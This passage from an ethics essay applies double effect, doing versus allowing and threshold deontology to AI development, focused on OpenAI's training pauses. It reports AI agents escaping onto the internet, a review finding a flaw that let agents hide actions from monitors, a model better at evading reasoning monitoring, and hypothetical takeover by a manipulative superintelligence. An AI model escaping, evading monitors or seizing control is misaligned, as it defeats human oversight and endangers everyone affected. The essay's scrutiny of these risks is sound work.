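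There is a good case that OpenAI's pauses meet this standard. The company says that its new security has brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run it. It moved staff from other work to safety and security. It also slowed down at a bad time for its business. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that investors were disappointed because OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18 percent between the first two quarters of the year, far more slowly than Anthropic's, while its operating loss for the quarter had risen to $12.3 billion. During the September pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training, and it also barred the models from the internet. By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up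 a product that was close to release.

On the other side of the argument, the pauses were short. The August pause in reinforcement learning and the September one totaled 25 days, and some training continued during the first. According to Liu, Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect only later releases. Just over three weeks after the large run resumed, another model got onto the internet, which suggests that the new safeguards were not ready.

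Outsiders also cannot easily check whether they are ready now. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI says its own tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a route that takes some effort.

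OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as writing that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping AI to improve itself. A company may release a model with known weaknesses if its other safeguards make up for them, but OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring, so a model that is better at evading it leaves less margin for error.

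OpenAI was nowhere near Walzer's limit on how much a company should give up. Bloomberg reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Another month's delay would have been expensive, but it would not have ruined OpenAI, and investors who disliked slower growth were still willing to buy shares. An executive might answer that more careful companies will fall behind less careful ones, so a company loses more by waiting than it seems to. That argument needs separate examination, since Anthropic has relied on it too.

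On balance, the pauses are a reasonable attempt to meet Walzer's standard where the risk is another break-in like the one in July, though the first pause ended too early. They do much less to meet it where the risk is extinction. A pilot's low flying counts in his favour only because it makes his bombs more accurate. Similarly, what OpenAI gives up by pausing matters morally only if the pause makes people safer, and OpenAI has not said how much its pauses reduced the chance of a catastrophe. When it announced the August pause, it promised to gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but did not say how much would be enough. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". If so, a company can't count on improving its safeguards after each new escape.

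### Do intentions matter at all?

Some philosophers reject the doctrine of double effect because they think a person's intentions have no bearing on what he may do. In a 1991 article on self-defence, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a weapons factory and a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to tell him that this depends on what he will intend when he drops the bombs, because he needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war rather than his own mind.

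She later made the same point about medicine. Debates over the care of dying patients have done much to revive interest in the doctrine, according to the encyclopedia entry *Double Effect, Principle or Doctrine of*. Suppose that only a probably fatal dose of morphine will relieve a dying woman's pain, and that she asks for it. If her doctor secretly hates her and hopes the drug will kill her, we will think badly of him. But few of us would tell him to leave her in agony until he can find a colleague with better motives.

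In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why intentions nevertheless seem to matter. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how other people decided, and he thinks the doctrine of double effect confuses the two uses. In his view, the pilot who bombs homes acts wrongly because frightening the enemy is not a good enough reason to kill civilians, while destroying a weapons factory sometimes is. The pilot's intention shows what was wrong with his thinking, but it doesn't make the bombing wrong.

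If Thomson and Scanlon are right, OpenAI's good intentions do not make its training any more permissible. If two companies ran the same training with the same safeguards and the same risk, either both would be permitted to go ahead or neither would, even if one's owners cared about humanity and the other's cared only about money. Their motives would still help predict what they will do next, since the first company is probably more likely to stop when its safety team finds a problem. But a critic of OpenAI could accept its good intentions and dispute only its reasons and its precautions. The company is also most open to criticism on those points under the doctrine itself, so the doctrine's supporters and opponents disagree less about OpenAI than about the pilots.

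Another objection is that it can be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Bennett pointed out that the second pilot only needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that the civilians are dead. He might be glad if they came back to life afterwards. So he can claim that he intended only to make them seem dead, and that their actual deaths were a regrettable side effect. Almost anyone could escape the doctrine in this way by describing their plan narrowly enough.

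Warren Quinn answered this in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989) by asking whether a person intends to involve the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. If he does intend to involve them, and it harms them, Quinn calls this direct agency. The second pilot intends to involve the civilians, since his plan works only if they are caught in the explosion. It makes no difference that he would be happy for them to recover later. The first pilot has no use for the people beside the factory, so the harm he does them is indirect. Quinn thought direct harm harder to justify because it treats people as material for somebody else's plan, an idea close to Kant's humanity formula.

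Quinn also partly answers Thomson. On his account, the second pilot's intention matters because it gives the victims a role they can object to, whatever else is in his mind. Thomson could reply that the people beside the factory are killed too, and may object just as strongly even though the pilot had no use for them.

On Quinn's test, the attack on Hugging Face was an indirect harm because OpenAI's plans didn't involve the company. Extinction would be indirect too. Quinn doesn't think this makes a harm permissible, only that it takes less to justify than if the plan had depended on the victims. Releasing a model can cause direct harm, however. A company might release a model early so that users find faults its tests missed. If its plan depends on people running into those faults, then on Quinn's account it is using them, even if it regrets their injuries. Users who understand this arrangement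 can agree to it, but the owner of a system that a user's agent breaks into hasn't agreed to it.

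## Proposals for AI to replace humanity: whom would extinction wrong?

A few prominent people in AI would accept or even welcome AI replacing humanity, though human extinction is not part of OpenAI's stated plan. The best known is Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded in July 2023 for a conference in Shanghai, he argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that we should prepare for this rather than fear it.

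In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that four points together make it inevitable that AI systems or AI-enhanced humans will succeed us. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on its behalf to stop AI research. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. They will then continue past the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks we can choose whether to be proud of these successors as our offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

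Sutton also objects to controlling such minds forever. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that giving advanced AI systems autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he wants people and machines to pursue different goals and cooperate to their mutual benefit. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he said in September 2025 that fears of AI are exaggerated and that people who benefit from these fears stoke them.

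Sutton does not run a major AI company, but Larry Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and accusing Elon Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species.

Some of the arguments for letting AI replace humanity are hard to dispute. If an AI system could think, feel and act morally, it would be wrong to mistreat it just because it was made of silicon. Parents also hope that their children will outlive them and do better than they did. But parents have no right to give a brilliant child their neighbours' houses, and developers likewise have no right to give AI what belongs to other people. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't excuse a developer for causing it, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't excuse murder. Cooperation is an attractive alternative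 to control, but people cooperate partly because each has something the other wants, and a superintelligence might want nothing from us except the land and energy we use.

A developer who set out to replace humanity would intend human extinction, which other developers only risk. If his plan involved killing people, he would intend mass murder. But if he expected everyone to live out their lives and simply have no children, he would intend only that there be no new people, and it is less obvious whom that would wrong.

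### Dying out and being gone

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state of there being no people left. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is bad too, and perhaps much worse. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, though nearly all reject killing anyone to bring it about.

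Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars shows what the first two views disagree about. With today's population, a war that killed 99 percent of people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. On an equivalence view, the second war is worse only because of those 80 million deaths. On Parfit's view, it is far worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live in those generations, assuming that humanity lasted another 10 million years at a constant population.

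Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view and doubts that superintelligence will kill us, mostly discusses what would be good or bad rather than right or wrong. But the distinction is useful to a deontologist too. Suppose a superintelligence killed everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because once it comes we no longer exist. Someone who combined his view with the equivalence view might find nothing bad in this extinction.

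The same reasoning would excuse a nurse who killed a friendless patient under anaesthetic. A deontologist can condemn the nurse without refuting Epicurus, because the life belonged to the patient and the nurse took it without permission. An instant extinction would spare eight billion people pain and grief, but it would wrong each of them in the same way.

An extinction that wrongs nobody alive would have to happen without killing. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. If it used good arguments and no coercion, an equivalence theorist would presumably not object. But Torres gives this system a "superpower" for "social manipulation", which is different from argument. If the system lied to people or secretly sterilised them, it would take away one of the most important decisions of their lives. Everyone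 who wanted a child would then have a complaint, even though nobody would die early.

### What living people could complain about

In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons a contractualist could give against extinction: it would prevent millions of people from existing, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepted only the last two, because only those give an actual person a complaint. Torres quotes her conclusion that an extinction with no involuntary bad effects on living people would not be wrong.

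The trauma could be severe even if nobody died early. Samuel Scheffler has argued that many of us would lose interest in much of what we value if we knew that humanity was about to end. Someone might see little point in starting a long research project or restoring an old house if nobody would benefit. David Benatar, who thinks it is always wrong to have children, concedes that the last generation might be miserable enough to justify creating a few more people to make the decline gentler.

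A conscious and morally good successor would answer part of this complaint, since it could look after the last old people and finish the woman's research, but it could not give grandchildren to a man who wanted them.

An AI successor's superiority to humans would not answer the complaint about killing. A surgeon may not take her patient's organs even if the five people who need them are kinder and cleverer than he is. A really good successor would also refuse to take over by killing us, so a developer who expects a massacre can't defend it by appealing to the virtue of the AI that carries it out. Living people could also object to losing control of their lives, just as citizens could object to a foreign king who took over their country without their consent, even if he governed it better than they had.

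### People who will never exist

Extinction would prevent trillions of possible lives, but it is odd to say that this wrongs the people who would have lived them, because someone who never exists has no life to lose and cannot complain. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that nothing in the theories of Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick rules out possible people having a claim to be brought into existence.

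Any claim that possible people have to exist would have to be very weak. Otherwise a couple who stopped at two children would wrong every other child they might have had. Such a claim would also be a poor argument against replacing humanity with AI, because possible AI minds would presumably have claims to exist too. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, about 2 × 10⁴³ for each of Sagan's future humans. If we added up everyone's claim to exist, we might have to let AI replace us.

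People who will actually live in the future are different, because a developer can make their lives worse, for example by building a system that a dictator's heirs use to spy on everyone for centuries. But even this case raises the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Such a system would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were still worth living, they could not say that the developer had made them worse off.

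Most of us think the dictator would still have acted wrongly. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, use acts that change who will exist as their main example of how morality requires more than respecting other people's rights. On their view, an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, which leaves room for a duty not to end humanity that is owed to nobody in particular. But the dictator's subjects lead worse lives than other people might have led. After extinction there would be no bad human lives, so something else would have to make causing it wrong.

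### Humanity as something valuable

Frick, who defended the riskier vaccine, proposed an answer in a separate 2017 article. He agrees that we don't owe it to possible people to create them, but he thinks humanity is valuable in itself because of what people can do, such as reason, act morally and make art. We would then have a reason to keep humanity going, much as we have a reason to preserve a great painting even though preserving it doesn't benefit the painting. If the last person on Earth burned down the Louvre for fun shortly before she died, she would wrong nobody, but many of us think she would still do something wrong.

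Hans Jonas argued for a new duty never to act in ways that destroy the possibility of future human life, because humans are the only beings we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do.

A conscious and morally good successor is a serious problem for both arguments. If humanity matters because people can reason and act morally, a successor that did these things at least as well would preserve what mattered. Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include such a successor. Torres notes that Bostrom once defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a superintelligence could kill every one of us without causing "human extinction". That definition wouldn't make the killings any less wrong. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* (2024) that philosophers use the word in many different ways. Two executives could therefore sign the same statement against extinction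 even if one of them hoped AI would replace us.

One reply is that we value particular things, not only their good qualities. You would not swap your daughter for a cleverer and kinder girl. Scheffler similarly says that valuing something involves wanting it to last. This gives us a reason to regret being replaced by even the best successor, but that reason is hard to turn into a constraint. If preserving humanity overrode everything else, a government could justifiably force women to have children when too few volunteered. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A deontologist could regret such a refusal but could not endorse forcing anyone to give birth, because that would use the mother merely as a means.

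The successor might also not be conscious. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, and a system could write moving poetry without feeling anything. A developer who thinks a conscious successor would make up for our absence must therefore consider the chance of replacing humanity with a system that isn't conscious.

Kant's remarks on history suggest another duty. In a 1784 essay he argued that human beings can fully develop their capacity for reason only as a species, with each generation passing on what it has learned. In 1793 he wrote of a duty to influence posterity so that it keeps improving. Human extinction would end that progress. A better successor might seem to complete it, since Kant thought the moral law applied to all rational beings and speculated about rational beings on other planets.

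But Kant also held that nobody can achieve another person's moral perfection, because it has to come from that person's own choices. A thief does not become honest by building an honest robot to take his place, and by the same reasoning humanity would not improve itself by building something better. Sutton could answer that our descendants' progress won't be our own achievement either, and that an AI trained on human books and arguments would be much like a later generation. Kant's remarks don't settle this, but they do not permit killing the present generation for the sake of a better one. He also found it strange that earlier generations should toil so that only later ones could enjoy the results.

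### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show in *The Paralysis Argument* that a rule against harming future people, however remote they are, would forbid almost everything. A critic of AI companies therefore probably can't avoid these difficulties by adopting that simpler rule.

Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay some other drivers. One of them conceives a child that evening, a moment later than he would have. A different sperm out of about 200 million reaches the egg, so a different child is born. She grows up, drives, delays other people and has children of her own, and the changes spread. According to figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, roughly one American motorist in a hundred is in a fatal crash at some point. So over the centuries your trip will lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and will prevent about as many.

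A consequentialist can let the two cancel out, but a deontologist who gives harming more weight than helping can't. If the trip causes n deaths and prevents n others, and causing a death counts w times as much as preventing one, the balance is

n − wn = −(w − 1)n

If a trip to buy groceries causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and the deaths you cause count 10 times as much, the trip would have to do as much good as saving 9,000 lives to be permissible. People would also die if you stayed at home, but you would apparently only be allowing their deaths. This reasoning implies that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen regard that conclusion as absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the usual constraints. The rule that would stop OpenAI from training a model would also stop a protester from blocking the road outside.

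They compare the drive to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar either way. A deontologist would say you may not roll, even though you are as likely to save a life as to end one.

### Ways out of paralysis

Perhaps, as James Lenman has proposed, we may ignore consequences that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no single probability can mark which consequences we may ignore, because such a cutoff, like a fixed risk limit, wouldn't depend on how many people might die.

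One could also defend the drive as being in everyone's interest beforehand, as Frick defended the riskier vaccine. You get your groceries, and for any particular person the drive is as likely to help as to harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a town that could buy a self-driving ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save a greater number of patients on board. Buying it might improve everyone's chances of survival, but they think it would be wrong for the town to run it.

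Being stricter about what counts as causing harm is more promising. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case in which you cut off a driver on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes a little differently. In a sense you caused that exact robbery, but few people would blame you. A reader of the post suggests that we normally say an act causes an event only if it makes events of that kind more likely. Your drive changes which crashes happen in future, but you have no reason to think it makes fatal crashes more likely.

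MacAskill and Mogensen give two examples which show that neither other people's choices nor a long chain of causes is enough to excuse you. An arms trader does harm when he sells weapons to a dictator, though the dictator's men do the shooting. You also do harm if you press a button on a magician's box after he tells you that doing so will kill someone in the front row, however complicated the machinery inside. But the trader and the person at the box both have reason beforehand to link their act to a death, and the driver has none, so the examples don't refute the stricter account of causing. An AI developer who thinks that a model might kill everyone is in the position of the person at the box, though with a lower chance of disaster.

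The post also argues that the benefits of ordinary acts may greatly outnumber the harms. If causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one, a drive is permissible as long as it prevents more than ten deaths for each one it causes. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and it is hard to see why a drive would prevent so many more deaths than it causes. But the benefits look much larger if we also count the ordinary pleasures of people who would not otherwise exist. The post points out that having a child sets off the same chain of remote harms as driving, so anyone who accepts the paralysis argument should think it wrong to have children. Few deontologists think this, which is a good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument, though it doesn't show where the mistake is.

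MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. An act meant to prevent extinction could be permissible, because its expected long-run benefits might outweigh its remote harms. Every other act would remain forbidden, so you would have to devote your whole life to posterity.

According to the post, their own reasoning rules out this way out too. Anyone who makes a long human future more likely also makes it likely that billions more people will suffer and hurt one another. If she is held responsible for each of those harms as something she did, and harms count for far more than benefits, saving humanity is among the worst things she could do. A rule against all remote harm therefore can't support a duty to prevent extinction, and might even require us to let it happen.

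On the stricter account of causing, a developer must not make future people's lives worse in ways he can foresee, so he may not help the dictator's heirs. He is not responsible for every crash that follows from his drive to work, and he does not have to justify himself to people who will never exist. Any further duty to keep humanity going depends on humanity's value, and a good enough successor might satisfy it. If everyone alive freely chose to have no children and leave the world to such a successor, the developer who built it might have contributed to a great loss without breaking a constraint. He would lose that defence if even one couple who wanted a child had to give up the chance because of him.

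## Andreessen's claim that delaying AI is murder: causing deaths and failing to prevent them

People whom AI might kill could complain about a developer's decision. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people whom AI might have saved also have a complaint, against anyone who slows it down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI could fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

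Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI might end. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* objected that venture capitalists like Andreessen gain the most from limiting the debate about AI. His financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but "murder" is inaccurate because a murderer normally intends to kill, and a legislator who votes for a pause doesn't intend anyone's death.

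Others have since made the point more carefully. Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Some defenders of fast development go further and say that a government that pauses AI by force harms the sick, just as a gunman harms a patient by stopping a surgeon from operating. Whether they are right depends on the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

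### Doing harm and allowing it

Most deontologists think killing someone is much harder to justify than letting someone die. Woollard points out in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that we can't tell whether the difference between the two matters until we know what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to define it.

Philippa Foot looked at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her view, you do harm if you start a boulder rolling towards a hiker, or push it on when it would have stopped. You only allow harm if you clear away a rock that would have stopped the boulder, or if you stand by. Warren Quinn asked instead whether your most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act, and he counted the actions of your possessions as well as your own. Suppose you are on a train and could stop it before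 it hits a man tied to the track, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thought that you kill him, because the train is acting for you.

On either account, a developer whose system kills people has done harm, while one who never builds the system allows people to die of diseases that were already killing them. Quinn's train example also suggests that a developer does harm if it sees that a system has become dangerous and leaves it running because its work is profitable, even if the developer never told the system to hurt anybody.

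Quinn also tried to explain why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If other people were allowed to kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, he argued, your body would belong to the community rather than to you, and the community could use it wherever it did the most good. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that other rights could protect people's control over their bodies, such as rights that gave priority to the upper half of the body, and that Quinn had not shown what is special about rights against being harmed. Woollard answers that for something to be yours, other people must not be allowed to damage it for their own purposes, or always to demand that you use it for theirs. So we need both a rule against doing harm and some permission to allow it.

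James Rachels saw no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent it. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Jones seems as bad as Smith. Quinn replied that two wrongs can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. The police can justify entering your house more easily than a burglar can, but if they break in without any justification, they act at least as badly as he does. Similarly, a developer who held back a safe, finished cure out of spite might be as wicked as a killer, but one who holds back a dangerous system has a reason that Jones lacked, which is to prevent the harm it could do.

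### Does a ban block a rescue?

The best form of Andreessen's point is that a government that bans advanced AI doesn't merely fail to save lives, but stops other people from building something that might save them. Philosophers have found it hard to classify cases like this as either causing deaths or failing to prevent them.

Jeff McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building and dies because an enemy pulls away the net that a firefighter had put under him. The enemy seems to have killed him. In another of McMahan's cases, an accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of a client's income to save lives in a poor village, and the client phones to cancel the gift. Most people would say that she has let the villagers die, but not that she has killed them, although she too removed a protection. McMahan argues that removing protection counts as allowing harm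 only if you provided the protection yourself, and only if it either needs more from you or has not yet begun to work.

By that test, a developer that cancels its own project is like the woman with the accountant, because the money and the work are its own and have not saved anyone yet. A government that cancels the project is more like a stranger who phones her accountant and stops a gift she wanted to make, so on McMahan's view the government does harm.

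Other philosophers disagree about the general case. Samuel Rickless thinks that people who remove a barrier to an existing threat, such as disease, only allow harm. Matthew Hanser puts preventing a rescue in its own category, and thinks it is no worse than allowing harm unless what the victim needs belongs to somebody else. AI models do belong to somebody else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think we should sacrifice more to avoid blocking a rescue than to carry one out, but less than to avoid killing. On most of these views, a ban is harder to justify than a refusal to fund AI research.

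But some rescues ought to be blocked. Suppose a surgeon is about to kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. A policeman stops her by force, and the five die. Nobody would call him a murderer, and he hasn't wronged the five, because they had no right to be saved in that way. Similarly, whether a ban on AI wrongs the sick depends on whether the developer was entitled to build the system. If the risk to everyone else was too high, the sick had no right to that rescue. Andreessen's argument has to assume that building advanced AI is permissible, so it can't establish this.

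The surgeon is certain to kill, whereas a developer may kill nobody. If the policeman had instead stopped an ambulance for slightly exceeding the speed limit, and the patient inside had died, he would bear serious responsibility for the death. A ban is easiest to defend when the risk is grave and the law covers only the systems that create it. A law against superintelligence that also stopped hospitals from using software to read X-rays would block a rescue that endangers almost nobody.

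Some legal scholars doubt that governments can appeal to the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that if executions deter murder, a state that refuses to execute is responsible for the murders it could have deterred. Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that even though a state has a special duty to protect people, failing to deter a murder is not morally equivalent to an execution, in which the state itself kills on purpose. Even if Sunstein and Vermeule were right, this would do little to support Andreessen's claim. A government responsible for every death it could have prevented would be responsible both for deaths from an AI launch it permitted and for deaths from a cure it delayed, so it would have to compare the two.

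### The arithmetic of a year's delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million deaths on average. The 62 million deaths therefore equal the expected deaths from

62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percent

If AI would have prevented every death during a one-year delay, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to below 9.24 percent.

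That assumption is very optimistic about AI. Some people would refuse treatment or be unable to get it, and no medicine prevents every accident. Researchers might also find some of the cures during the year without superintelligence. The time needed to develop cures after a launch doesn't change the estimate much, because a year's delay would push back the whole schedule by a year. But if AI would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.19 points.

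Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. Suppose AI cures diseases without stopping ageing, and the people it saves live 15 more years on average. In an extinction, the average person would lose about 40 years. A year's delay would then save as many years of life as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by only 0.28 percentage points. If AI did stop ageing, the people who died during the delay would lose centuries, as would everyone else in an extinction, and the required cut would return to about 0.76 points.

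A deontologist who thinks killing is worse than failing to save can add a weight to the sum. If D people die during the delay, AI would have saved a fraction f of them, N people are alive, and killing someone is w times as bad as failing to save someone, the developer should wait whenever the delay lowers the risk by more than

f × D / (w × N)

The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Killing is no worse than failing to save | Killing is ten times as bad |
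|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| A quarter | 0.19 | 0.019 |

The extra weight on causing deaths applies to the developer's decision because the developer would be doing the killing. A government that permits a launch doesn't itself kill anyone, so it can't simply apply the same weight to its own decision.

Even the weighted sum can't settle the matter for most deontologists. It only compares launching now with launching a year from now, which is enough only if one of the two is permissible. Suppose the risk is 8 percent and another year of safety work would lower it by half a point. That would prevent 41 million deaths on average, fewer than the 62 million that an immediate launch might prevent, so launching now comes out ahead on the unweighted sum. Someone who thinks that nobody may impose an 8 percent chance of death on the whole world will say that the developer may not launch at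 either time. The sum also leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to it. Häggström criticised Bostrom's own calculation for the same omission.

People's reactions to such figures also depend on the wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one plan would certainly save 200 people and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain plan. When the researchers described the same plan as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. Andreessen's phrase "cost lives" has a similar effect, because it describes deaths as losses relative to a world in which AI has already cured people.

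Some critics think such experiments show that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is only an effect of wording. Frances Kamm answers with a case in which everyone stands to lose the life they already have. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town, and you are driving five healthy people to hospital for a drug that will protect them. You can get there in time only by running over a healthy man who is blocking the road, and you still may not do it.

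### May a rescuer endanger bystanders?

None of this means that a developer can ignore 62 million deaths. For Kant, though, the duty to help others is imperfect, so it doesn't require a scientist to work on a particular disease or forbid her to retire early. Someone who dies of a disease she might have cured next year has no complaint against her, unless she had promised to continue.

The duty to rescue can be much stricter than that. In 1972 Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Having given money to charity last week would not excuse you from saving the child. The duty is so strict because one particular child needs help now, and you can give it with little sacrifice and without endangering anyone. If a company already had a tested cure for malaria, its duty to release it would be nearly as strict. A company that might build a superintelligence,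 which might discover cures, is more like the scientist. It has a good reason to help, but it can do so in another way, such as building less capable systems that search for drugs.

An imperfect duty can sometimes justify putting bystanders at risk, but the risk has to be small compared with the good. We let ambulances drive through red lights, for example. Suppose that hurrying raises a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. Ambulances then save an average of 5,000 people for each person they kill. In the example of the 8 percent risk, launching a year early saves at most 62 million people and kills an extra 41 million on average. We would not let ambulances run red lights if they saved only about three people for every two they killed, as in this example.

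The people at risk from AI are also the people it might save, which is why Bostrom compares launching it to surgery. But a duty to rescue people doesn't include a right to risk their lives when they have refused to take that risk.

A developer that has already built a dangerous system also has a duty to stop it from causing harm, and this duty comes before rescuing others. Jason Hanna discusses an example in which a woman has poisoned a pot of tea and can still warn the man who is about to drink it. If she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, she apparently has to warn him, even though she would normally have to save the five. If she doesn't warn him, she will have killed him by poisoning the tea. Similarly, a company whose AI agents are loose on the internet should contain them before it uses its staff and computers to look for cures, even if the cures would save more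 people.

### Moore's threshold and Alexander's objections

A developer might concede all this and argue that the stakes are so high that the ordinary rules no longer apply. The legal philosopher Michael Moore gave the best-known defence of this kind of exception in a 1989 article on torture, where he called himself a threshold deontologist. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks that once enough innocent people are in danger, it may even be a duty to kill or torture one innocent person to save them.

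Moore compares the constraint to a dam. Water can rise behind it for a long time without any effect downstream, but spills over once it reaches the top. His threshold is very high. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes him as doubting whether any real decision an interrogator faces would reach it. Thomas Nagel has suggested a lower threshold, at which killing an innocent person might be permissible if it were the only way to save fifty others.

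The main argument for a threshold is that the alternative seems monstrous. If terrorists will destroy a city unless the authorities punish one innocent man, an absolutist has to let them destroy it. Saul Smilansky, who uses this example, thinks it may be right to punish the man, but he denies that anyone can do so as a deontologist. In his view, people who accept a threshold are really pluralists, who follow deontology some of the time and consequentialism the rest of the time. Cook replies that a threshold as high as Nagel's still gives constraints far more weight than consequences, and that absolutists and threshold deontologists would agree about what is wrong in nearly all situations.

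That reply works for policemen and doctors, whose decisions rarely put a whole city at risk, but it works less well for AI, where people on every side believe that billions of lives are at stake. Even if the threshold is a million lives rather than fifty, the stakes as they see them will usually exceed it.

Larry Alexander's main objection is that the threshold is arbitrary, with no clear reason to set it at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Cook would set it by people's ordinary moral intuitions, and would set it lower for lying than for killing. But Kahneman and Tversky's results are a reason for caution, because rewording the question could change the answer. It is also doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about the difference between a million deaths and eight billion.

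Alexander also shows that a threshold gives odd results when the number of people in danger is just below it. Suppose you may kill one innocent person to save a thousand, but only 999 are in danger. If you push one more person into danger, you may then kill the innocent person and save everyone else. It seems absurd that you could gain permission to kill by making the situation worse. A defender can answer that nobody may rely on an emergency he created to get that permission. A company that made AI more dangerous by hurrying could not then cite the danger as its reason for breaking the rules.

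A third difficulty is what you may do once the threshold has been passed. If a thousand people are in danger, may you kill 999 others to save them? If the dam analogy holds, you may not, because only the water above the top spills over. But then we need another rule for how many people you may kill for a given excess over the threshold.

Moore replies to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd. He argues that the more stringent obligation takes priority both below and above the threshold. The duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save three lives, but less stringent than the duty to save a million. The threshold is the point at which the two duties are equally stringent, so nobody has to add it to the theory to escape a counterexample.

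This explains why there is a threshold, but not where it is. It also makes the view resemble the weighted sum in the table, which counts killing as fifty or a thousand times as bad as failing to save. An absolutist would call this merely consequentialism with extra weight on killing. The threshold deontologist can at least answer that the surgeon still may not kill one patient to save five.

### The same threshold for both sides

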